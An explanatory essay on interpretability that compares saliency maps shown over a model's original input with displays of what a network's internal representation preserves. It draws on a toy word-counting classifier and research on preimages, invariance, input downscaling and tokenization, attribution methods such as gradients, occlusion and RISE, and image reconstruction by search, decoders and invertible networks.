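# Whether to explain a model's decision with the original input or with what the model kept of it

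## What a model keeps of its input and how an explanation can show it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a score, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it. Training adjusts these calculations until the outputs are mostly right, but it leaves no record of reasons that a person could read. People who depend on a model's decisions or have to repair it therefore want explanations of individual decisions, and many researchers are trying to provide them.

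Many explanations show people the original input with colour over the parts that mattered most to the output. But a network rarely needs all of its input. For example, a model that names the animal in a photograph hardly needs the exact shade of the sky, and may discard it several layers before the output. An explanation could instead show the input without the information the network has discarded. Choosing between these two kinds of explanation requires a clear idea of what a network keeps, which is easier to describe with a little notation.

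### Representation, invariance and preimage

Let x be the original input: the image, sound or text as a person would see or hear it. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, split an image model f into two functions that run one after the other:

f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x))

Φ is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, and Ψ is the part from that layer to the output. Activations are the numbers a network computes at one place inside it for one input. The representation is the activations at the chosen layer, z = Φ(x), treated as the network's encoding of the input. Any layer can be chosen, so one model has many representations of the same input.

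An example is a very small text model designed to detect reports of animal attacks. Φ counts how often each word occurs. Ψ gives 2 points for each "bites", 0.5 for each "dog" or "man", and nothing for any other word. The model flags a sentence that scores at least 2. "Dog bites man" scores 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and "Man bites dog" also scores 3 because its word counts are the same. All six orderings of these three words have the same representation.

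Some working classifiers come close to this. The review *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes deep averaging networks, which average a list of numbers for each word and classify the average. A related model, fastText, also treats text as a collection of words but adds short word sequences to recover some local order. *Ask the GRU* (2016) notes that plain averaging amounts to a linear model on word counts, and gives two abstracts that such a model confuses: one about deep learning and not LDA (an older method for finding topics in text), the other about LDA and not deep learning. Averaging also loses length, since a sentence written twice has the same average as the sentence written once.

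An invariance is a difference between inputs that leaves a representation unchanged. Word order is an invariance of the counting model. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), which revisits Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch's 1947 work on how a nervous system could recognise a chord in any key, gives the usual formal definition. For a group G of transformations, here the six reorderings, a representation Φ is invariant if Φ(g·x) = Φ(x) for every g in G. Averaging any feature over all the transformed inputs gives an invariant representation. Suppose the feature is 1 when the first word is "dog" and 0 otherwise. "Dog" comes first in two of the six orders, so the average is 1/3 whichever order the sentence started in, and it can't be used to tell who bit whom. The paper warns that averaging can discard information that the task needed.

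The preimage of a representation is the set of all inputs that produce it, or nearly produce it. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the preimage of the counts "bites 1, dog 1, man 1" is the six orderings of those words. The preimage of the final score, 3, is larger and also includes "bites dog dog" and "dog" written six times. "The dog bites a man" scores 3 as well. Its representation is different because Φ counts "the" and "a", but Ψ gives those words no points. So a representation can keep information that the rest of the model never uses. A model's view displays only what a chosen representation preserves, so a view based on the counts would still include "the" and "a".

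Image models show the same growth on a larger scale. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) produced five different images from the 1,000 numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final probabilities, and called all five "practically equivalent" to the model. Invariance increased layer after layer, though several layers still held photographically accurate information. Rombach and colleagues also draw many samples from the preimage, to see which features the representation preserves. Those features stay constant across the samples, while the discarded ones vary.

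### Why lost information does not come back

In a feedforward network, where each layer takes its input only from the layer before, later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has lost. If Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then Ψ receives the same numbers in both cases and must return the same output, however complicated Ψ is. No later layer of the counting model could distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because the two sentences have the same word counts.

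Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, state the point for partial losses. They use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the fact to predict, Ŷ the network's prediction, and h<sub>j</sub> and h<sub>i</sub> an earlier and a later layer. Then

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h<sub>j</sub>) ≥ I(Y; h<sub>i</sub>) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ)

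Suppose "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" occur equally often, and Y is who did the biting. The original sentence gives one bit of information about Y. The word counts are the same for both sentences, so they give zero bits about Y, as does every layer after them.

The argument holds only if Φ(x) includes everything that later layers receive. A connection that skips the chosen layer can carry information around it, and a single activation can lack information that neighbouring activations hold. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. At the position where the model produces its answer, the activations held the count but had largely lost the letter's identity. The letter's own position, which had supplied the count, still encoded both the count and the letter.

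Some of the information a model appears to recover comes from its learned weights. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) finds that the numbers a model first assigns to a token do not fully encode its letters. Later layers reconstruct the letters when the model has to spell. This does not break the rule, because the token still identifies the word and the weights hold what the model learned about its spelling in training. Similarly, a network given the counts for "dog", "bites" and "man" could fill in the more usual order, but it would give the same order for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

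### Exact loss and practical loss

A surprising result complicates the strict definitions for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard decoder-only transformers, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point, almost surely give every prompt its own representation. The proof treats the distance between the representations of two different prompts as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, that distance is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set that a random starting point has probability zero of landing in. The authors rule out the first case by giving a setting where the distance is not zero, then show that ordinary training steps cannot move the parameters into that set.

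The word counter fails at that step. It represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically whatever points it assigns to each word, so the distance between them is always zero. This loss is built into its architecture, unlike that of a standard language model. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same representation. They also recovered prompts exactly from the activations at a single layer. They leave open whether these results extend to vision transformers.

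Taken strictly, then, the preimage of a language model's representation contains only the prompt itself, which explains nothing. The words "or nearly" in the definition of a preimage are therefore needed to let in other inputs. Huang and colleagues define an ε-preimage as all inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of the activation under study. If an activation barely changes when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", it encodes that the subject is John and, for practical purposes, little else. They use a threshold because later parts of a network can use a large difference more easily than a tiny one. But the researcher chooses both ε and how to measure distance, so what the explanation shows depends partly on those choices. Huang and colleagues varied ε until the samples showed a coherent concept.

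The distance between a model's representations of different prompts varies widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but its worst-case measure of separation shrank substantially with longer texts and with aggressive quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision. Nikolaou and colleagues instead saw the smallest distances grow under quantization. These results need not conflict, because the two works measure separation differently. The measure that shrank compares distances between representations with distances between prompts. Still, the results make it hard to give one figure for how much of its input a model keeps in practice.

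### Losses before the first layer

Some information never reaches the network because software first resizes images and splits text into tokens. These steps belong inside Φ, since the original input is what a person would see before them.

According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending images to its Claude models, an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 by 1449 for newer models, which leaves about 45% of the pixels, and to 1456 by 819 for the others, which leaves about 14%. Anthropic warns that small text may become less legible, and the models receive none of the file's metadata. Even an ordinary scanned page can shrink. In Anthropic's example, an A4 sheet of 1075 by 1520 pixels becomes 924 by 1307.

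In medicine the reduction can be much larger. Chest X-rays have roughly 2000 by 2500 pixels, but according to *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*, most studies that train models to outline organs or disease on them first shrink them to 224 by 224, about 1% of the pixels. The paper warns that this may remove subtle signs of disease. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* used 512 by 512 because its radiologists had difficulty seeing pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) at the usual smaller sizes. A heat map drawn over the full-size X-ray would highlight detail that the model never received.

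How much of a text a model keeps depends heavily on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2023) gives a minimal example of loss, in which a tokenizer that knows neither "cows" nor "birds" turns both "two cows" and "two birds" into "two" followed by a marker for an unknown word. More often, the loss comes from cleaning up the text before splitting it. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) lists lowercasing, stripping accents, removing punctuation and merging spaces, each of which can turn different texts into the same one. *TokSuite* (2025) describes a common clean-up of Unicode characters that replaces some characters with similar-looking standard ones, after which the original characters cannot be recovered from the tokens.

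*Morpheus* (2026), which introduces a tokenizer for Turkish, measured how often several tokenizers could reproduce running text exactly. Two common types, BPE and Unigram, did so 98.7% of the time. WordPiece did so 24.2% of the time, mainly because it does not record whether a punctuation mark was attached to the word before it. Splitting the text did not cause the losses in any of the three, and a version of BPE that works on raw bytes loses nothing. If the word counter lowercases its text and strips punctuation, "Dog bites man!" and "dog bites man?" become the same input before any counting starts.

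### The displays

For the word counter, the main options look like this.

| Display | What it gives for "Dog bites man" | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map on the original | The sentence, with "bites" in strong colour (2) and "dog" and "man" in faint colour (0.5 each) | That order made no difference |
| Original with unneeded words removed | "bites" | The points from "dog" and "man", and the indifference to order |
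| Model's view | An unordered list: bites 1, dog 1, man 1 | How many points each word earned |
| Reconstructions | Sample sentences such as "man bites dog" and "bites dog man" | The points, and which order the writer used |
| Original with losses marked | The sentence, with a note that any order gives the same result | Any loss that nobody has looked for |

The shortened sentence works because "bites" alone is worth 2 points and so still triggers the flag, while "dog" and "man" together are worth only 1. A heat map is based on attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input mattered. They are easy to read off here because the points add up. But the heat map colours individual words, so it can't show that the model ignored the order between them. If "dog" and "man" were swapped, each word would keep its colour.

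Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds two forms. A second model can write an explanation, or the explanation can show other inputs that the first model treats as similar. For the word counter, the input most similar to "Dog bites man" would be "Man bites dog", at a distance of zero.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the reader's purpose

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

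An explanation that helps people perform better also isn't necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also think no explanation can be fully faithful, because every explanation is an approximation and loses information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

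They treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and note that such maps usually assume the parts contribute independently. In the word counter, that assumption holds exactly, and the scores 2, 0.5 and 0.5 are correct and add up to the output. A reader who sees "bites" highlighted between "dog" and "man" may still conclude that the model recognised a dog attacking a man. This mistake comes from showing the scores on the original sentence, which includes the word order that the model discarded. The unordered list prevents the mistake but looks less like an explanation.

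The best display may depend on who is reading. Lipton argues that "interpretability" covers several different aims, and that a claim to provide it should specify which one. An engineer who finds that the word counter has flagged "Man bites dog" learns most from the list, because it shows that no change to the points can fix the error; the representation itself has to include order. For someone contesting a decision, Lipton writes, an explanation has to offer falsifiable reasons and a way to challenge them. Suppose the flag sends a warning to the dog's owner. The owner needs the original sentence, because the complaint is that it doesn't report a dog biting anyone. The owner also needs to know that the model ignored order, which the highlighted sentence alone would not reveal. A researcher studying the representation may have little interest in this one sentence and would rather see many members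 of its preimage side by side.

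## The case for showing the original input

The main argument for heat maps is that they show the original input under the colours, but what the colours add depends on the method used to produce them. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides these methods into gradient methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each input value, and perturbation methods, which change the input and run the model again.

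### Computing the attributions

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

f(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

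Here f is the score for one class. The gradient w gives the rate at which that score changes with each pixel value, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among its three gradients.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that this breaks down for the linear model itself. Its gradient is w whatever the image, so every image gets the same map. The word counter has the same problem: the gradient gives "bites" a 2 even in sentences that don't contain the word. Fong and Vedaldi asked instead how the score responds when someone starts to delete parts of the input, which leads to gradient times input:

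a<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> · ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>

When the gradient is multiplied by the input, a missing word scores zero because its count is zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

Occlusion measures such an effect directly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. For a covered region R, the attribution is the drop in the score:

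a<sub>R</sub> = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

The grey of the square is the baseline, the value that replaces the removed part of the picture. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, because the other copy keeps the score up. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions instead. A pixel's score is the average output over all the masks that keep it:

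a<sub>i</sub> = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M<sub>i</sub> = 1]

M is a random mask, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. In practice the method runs the model on N masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the output it produced:

a<sub>i</sub> ≈ (1 / (N · E[M<sub>i</sub>])) · Σ<sub>k</sub> f(x ⊙ M<sub>k</sub>) · M<sub>k,i</sub>

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. They drew each mask on a 7 by 7 grid and enlarged it with soft edges, since masking single pixels would need far more samples and could make the outputs erratic. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that one must ignore the soft edges, which dim some pixels without removing them, to treat a pixel's score as exactly an average over the masks that keep it.

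The methods can give different results for the word counter, which gives "Dog bites man" 3 points. Capping the score at 2 doesn't change which sentences the model flags, since the threshold is 2, but it does change the attributions. The RISE figures are based on masks that keep each word with probability one half.

| Method | "bites", "dog", "man" without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
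| Gradient times input | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| RISE | 2.5, 1.75, 1.75 | 2, 1.375, 1.375 |

With the cap, a small change to any count leaves the score at 2, so both gradient methods return zeros. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with the same problem. Moving its two inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, but the gradient at −1 is zero. In the capped example, occlusion still identifies "bites" because removing it lowers the score to 1, but removing "dog" alone doesn't change the score.

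RISE gives "dog" some credit because some of the masks that keep "dog" remove "bites". The four combinations that keep "dog" score 0.5 for the word alone, 1 with "man", 2 with "bites" and 2 with both, for an average of 1.375. A word with no effect on the score would get 1.25, the average over all eight combinations, so only the excess over 1.25 counts as credit.

Researchers still use occlusion to check other maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid patches of chest X-rays to see which ones changed the answers of medical models that read both images and text. They compared the results with maps of attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. In the four models that made real use of the image, the two were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.050 and −0.168.

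### Evidence that people already share

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that an explanation has to be in terms people understand, whatever features the model uses. Its method, LIME, hides random words or image patches and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, so it can score whole words even if the classifier works on long lists of numbers. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use what they know about these symptoms to reject a bad prediction.

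Lipton similarly argues that deep networks have an advantage because they usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which have an intuitive meaning. A patient, their doctor and a second doctor can all examine the same X-ray and dispute the diagnosis without first learning how the network encodes X-rays.

Medical researchers still use this display. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), which presents a system for outlining brain tumours, lays a separate heat map over the original MRI scan for each type of tumour region. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which traces gradients back only as far as a late layer and stretches the resulting coarse map over the image.

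Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend such maps even though they only approximate the model's reasoning. They argue that people also rely on human experts, whose explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgements. They cite Senoner and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had heat maps. Experts with the maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This is good evidence for adding a map to a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the original works better than a model's view, because nobody in the comparison had the latter.

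The radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, were less impressed and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five of the seven radiologists fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

Familiar terms can also fail to explain a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that decision, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

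### No second model between reader and data

Petsiuk and colleagues call RISE a "first-person" explanation because it comes from probing the model itself. A "third-person" explanation needs an additional model, trained on explanations that people wrote or drew. Lipton describes one such system, in which a second model learned to explain a program's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Its accounts could sound plausible without being faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also objects that people have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong. She recommends using models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

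Working with the original input also makes a claim easy to test. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest region whose removal would make a network stop recognising an object. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box there raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the region their own method found lowered it considerably. Anyone with the photograph and access to the model can repeat that test.

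But this argument favours certain methods more than it favours showing the original. LIME fits a second model, although a small one. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains a whole network to produce heat maps, because perturbation methods have to run the model being explained many times for each image. The word counter's unordered list, on the other hand, shows what the model kept without needing a second model. Showing the original still has one advantage, which is that a faulty heat map leaves the photograph underneath intact, whereas a faulty decoder can change the picture itself.

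### Two models on the same input

Each model has its own layers and representations, so the original input is the obvious common reference for comparing models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. It had learned from words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. They trained the second on data with many such words removed, and it scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites.

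They then showed people without machine learning expertise the same posts, with each classifier's important words highlighted, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most picked the second, although the first had scored higher when tested on the posts. However, both classifiers used individual words as input features, so highlighting words suited them unusually well. The experiment doesn't show how well people would choose between models whose features don't correspond to words.

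The same colours in a saliency map may also mean different things for different models. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest, while the transformer's were close to uniform and agreed poorly with two other methods. A reader comparing the two models' maps would therefore partly be comparing how well Grad-CAM works on each model.

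### Noticing what the model overlooked

Petsiuk and colleagues include a photograph of several sheep in which a standard image classifier also detects a cow. Their maps indicate that the classifier recognises only the white sheep and classifies the black one as a cow. A reader can spot the mistake because the black sheep is still in the picture. If the display for "sheep" showed only the parts of the photograph that supported that label, the reader would see some white sheep and nothing would seem to be missing.

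The point holds for any model's view, because inputs with the same representation produce the same view. This is why the dog owner can't contest the word counter's warning with the unordered list alone. Even Rudin, a critic of heat maps, accepts that they can help people see which part of an image a classifier leaves out. She objects that they don't explain what it does with the rest. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical.

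This is a good argument for showing the original, but not for showing it alone, because a reader has to compare it with what the model kept to see what was omitted. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They first showed 27 graduate students ten original photographs with only the classifier's predictions, and 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw the same photographs with explanations that isolated the important patches, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The study had no control group, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change.

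It is risky to read the faint areas of a heat map as the parts of the input the model ignored. For the capped word counter, occlusion gives "dog" a score of zero although the model counts the word, and the gradient gives every word a score of zero.

Chapagai and colleagues tested a practical version of this argument, that a reader will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. They measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, then checked whether this separated correct detections of disease from false ones. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the maps scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, while the models' confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011, at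 that hospital or at sites elsewhere in the United States and in Vietnam. A map concentrated on the chest was therefore little evidence that the decision was right, although a radiologist may see more in a map than this measure captures, as the results of Senoner and colleagues suggest.

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus took individual features in their network and displayed the nine image patches that activated each one most, next to projections of the activations back into pixels. The patches for one feature seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it responded to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front. The patches were still necessary because the projections alone would not have shown what those objects were.

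## The case for showing images as the model represents them

A heat map can't show that a face-recognition model treats a smiling and a frowning photograph of one person alike, just as it can't show that the word counter ignores order. Rombach and colleagues object that earlier visualisation methods don't explicitly account for such invariances. They write that users lack an explanation of the concepts a model has learned to represent and those it has learned to ignore. The ignored concepts are difficult to show because the representation no longer contains them, so the researchers sample its preimage, the set of inputs that produce the same representation.

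When software shrinks an image before sending it to a model, the result is still an image, so it is easy to show to users. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a guide by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends always giving users a preview of the shrunken image.

Deeper layers of the network contain only activations, so someone has to work out which images could have produced them. Researchers had developed three main ways to do this by 2020, and a toy model helps to compare them. The model takes images of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and represents each image by its total brightness. The original input (0.8, 0.2) has the representation 1, as does every other pair that adds up to 1. The model has therefore lost the information about which pixel is brighter.

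### Searching for an image that matches

The oldest method needs no second model. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, start with random noise and adjust its pixels until its representation matches that of the original. They look for the image x that minimises

C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x)

Here x₀ is the original input, and the fraction measures how far the candidate's representation is from the target. R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and C sets how much weight a close match gets relative to that penalty. At each step, the program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts the pixels to lower it. The network's weights stay fixed. An image whose representation matched the target exactly would be a metamer of the original.

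The penalty keeps the search close to the kind of image the network learned from, since the network's behaviour on anything else is more or less arbitrary. Mahendran and Vedaldi had no exact definition of a natural image, so they used simple rules that penalised pixel values outside a normal range and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In most experiments on deep networks, they also shifted the image randomly by a few pixels between steps, which made the results crisper.

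In the toy model, a search without a penalty on differences between neighbours changes both pixels equally. Starting from (0.1, 0.3) it ends at (0.4, 0.6), and starting from (0.9, 0.5) it ends at (0.7, 0.3). Both results have the right total but differ in which pixel is brighter, so comparing them shows that the model lost this information. Adding the penalty would pull both results towards (0.5, 0.5) and hide the loss.

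Different results could also mean that some searches had failed. To check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. The quality of the match hardly varied between starts, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except with the strongest penalty. With a suitable C for each layer, the network also gave most reconstructions, usually more than 80%, the same class as the original.

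Their most striking images came from the deep layers of a classifier called VGG-VD. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, one late layer produced birds with their legs in slightly different positions, and a still later layer produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different places and sizes. They concluded that the deepest layers treat the original and a scramble of its parts as equivalent. This is good evidence for showing images as the model represents them, because a heat map over the original photograph would have shown one intact bird.

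In the same work, however, thirteen people repeatedly compared two reconstructions made with different penalties and chose the one that was easier to understand. They preferred at least a weak penalty at every layer tested, and a strong one for the very deep layers. The most readable pictures of deep layers therefore depend most on the researchers' rules about what images look like.

### Training a decoder to predict the average

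Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder instead. They ran AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and saved its activations. For each layer they then trained a separate network f to predict the photograph from those activations, with the squared error ‖x − f(z)‖² as the measure of failure. The best possible predictor under that measure is

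f(z) = E[x | Φ(x) = z]

which is the average of all natural images with the representation z, weighted by how common they are.

Suppose that half of the toy model's training images with a total of 1 are (0.8, 0.2) and half are (0.2, 0.8). If the decoder always outputs (0.8, 0.2), its squared error per pixel is 0 for half the images and 0.36 for the rest, or 0.18 on average. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), the error is always 0.09. The decoder therefore learns to produce an even grey. In a photograph, the same effect appears as blur, and Dosovitskiy and Brox use the amount of blur to measure the level of invariance.

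This reading depends on the training images. If (0.8, 0.2) were three times as common as (0.2, 0.8), the average would be (0.65, 0.35). The left side would look brighter, even though the representation contains no information about which side was brighter.

Once trained, the decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's search took about 6 seconds. Dosovitskiy and Brox could also reconstruct colours and rough contours even from AlexNet's predicted class probabilities, whereas the search's reconstructions from the higher layers had lost colour and position completely.

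Both results can be correct. The search accepts any image whose representation is close enough to the target, so it can return one with the wrong colours if colour changes the activations only slightly. A decoder can learn to use those small differences. It can also predict colours from the rest of the scene, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders often coloured grass and sky correctly from features computed on greyscale images. The two displays therefore don't show how much AlexNet's late layers encode about colour or whether the classification depends on it.

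Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested how much of the information loss came from learning to classify. They retrained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder, with reproducing the image as the only goal. The decoder could then reconstruct the photographs almost perfectly from the fifth layer. That layer can evidently hold nearly the whole image, and it keeps less in the original AlexNet because that network was trained to label images correctly.

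An average also may not have the representation it was meant to illustrate. In the toy model, the average (0.5, 0.5) keeps the same representation because it still adds up to 1, but nothing guarantees that an average will do so in a deep network. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) tested a generator that refines a rough image in steps. With one step it returns roughly the average of the matching images, and with more steps it returns a sample from among them. For ConvNeXt, a modern classifier, the one-step images were closer to the originals pixel by pixel than the multi-step images, scoring 21.87 against 20.78 on a scale where higher is better. But when the researchers ran ConvNeXt on the generated images, the one-step images' representations were about twice as far from the target, at a distance of 0.105 against 0.052.

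### Sampling what the model discarded

Rombach and colleagues avoid averages by producing complete possible inputs one at a time. They begin with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and restore it. The encoder E turns the original input x into a short code z̄ = E(x), and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. Since D can restore the image, the code must contain nearly everything in the image, including what the model under study discarded.

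The next step separates what the model kept from what it discarded. Rombach and colleagues train an invertible network t, whose calculations can run in either direction without losing information. It receives the code z̄ along with the model's representation z = Φ(x), and returns a list of numbers v:

v = t(z̄ | z)

Training makes v look like random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, whatever z is. If that succeeds, v contains nothing that z already reveals. And because t is invertible, v and z together still determine the full code, so v must hold exactly what z lacks. For each training image, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant,

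½‖v‖² − log |det ∂t/∂z̄|

The first term pulls every v towards zero. The network could satisfy this term by squeezing all codes into the same small region, and the second term prevents this.

To display a representation, the researchers draw a random v, run t backwards to get a code, and turn the code into an image:

v ~ N(0, 1), z̄ = t⁻¹(v | z), x̄ = D(z̄)

They then repeat this with new values of v and compare the images to see what stays the same. In the toy model, positive values of v might produce images close to (0.8, 0.2) and negative values images close to (0.2, 0.8), so the total would stay at 1 while the bright side changed.

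| Method | Result for a total brightness of 1 | How the loss appears |
|---|---|---|
| Search from noise | (0.4, 0.6) from one start, (0.7, 0.3) from another | Differences between runs |
| Trained decoder | (0.5, 0.5) | Blur |
| Sampling with an invertible network | Close to (0.8, 0.2) or close to (0.2, 0.8) | Differences between samples |

The same autoencoder can be used for every layer and every model, so comparisons between models are fairer because one network produces all the images. Only t needs new training each time. The samples also look far more natural than those from a directly trained decoder. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, and lower scores are better. Samples based on AlexNet's final output scored 27.4, against 352.6 for the decoder. At the fifth layer the scores were much closer, at 23.6 and 25.2. However, FID measures realism,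 which a decoder may achieve by inventing detail.

### What the samples revealed

Rombach and colleagues applied their method to FaceNet, a face-recognition model. FaceNet turns each face into 512 numbers, called an identity embedding, and photographs of the same person should get similar numbers. They took 100 faces and generated 250 samples for each at several layers. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that most of the information FaceNet discards is lost in its deepest layers. Pose varied more at deeper layers, as expected of a model that has to recognise people from any angle.

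Glasses, however, stayed visible at every layer. The researchers also edited faces, changing one of six features at a time, such as hair colour, age or smile, and measured how far the identity embedding moved. The embedding was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. The researchers suggest that FaceNet would fail to identify people correctly after they put on glasses.

The samples are good evidence that FaceNet keeps information about glasses, which people can take off. It is less certain that this leads to mistakes, because a shift in the embedding causes one only if it is large enough to make two photographs of one person look like two people. The edits also changed more than the intended feature. Editing gender, for example, also altered hair length. A heat map over one face might have highlighted the glasses too, but it would not have shown that FaceNet was discarding pose while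 keeping the glasses.

In another experiment, Rombach and colleagues made tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph of a Siamese cat, calculated to cause an error. ResNet-101, a widely used classifier, then labelled the cat a mountain lion, though the two photographs look almost the same to a person. The researchers computed v from the unaltered photograph, combined it with the model's representation of the altered one at successive layers, and decoded the results. The decoded images looked more like a mountain lion in later layers. The original input is close to useless as an explanation here, because it shows a Siamese cat whether the model is right or wrong.

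The method can also show what a model learns to discard during training. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits with random colours, which didn't help with the task. After 4,000 training steps, its representation explained 2.57% of the variation in digit identity and 38.44% of the variation in background colour. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 36.08% and 2.76%. The model had dropped most of the colour information before its final layer, though it could have kept the colours and had that layer ignore them. Displaying the representation can show which of these happened, whereas the finished model's output might look the same either way.

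Rombach and colleagues then compared two copies of the classifier ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on stylised versions that keep objects' shapes but replace their textures. Geirhos and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that ordinary training makes such networks rely on texture and that training on stylised images corrects this. Since the two copies had the same architecture, a difference between their samples would probably come from the training.

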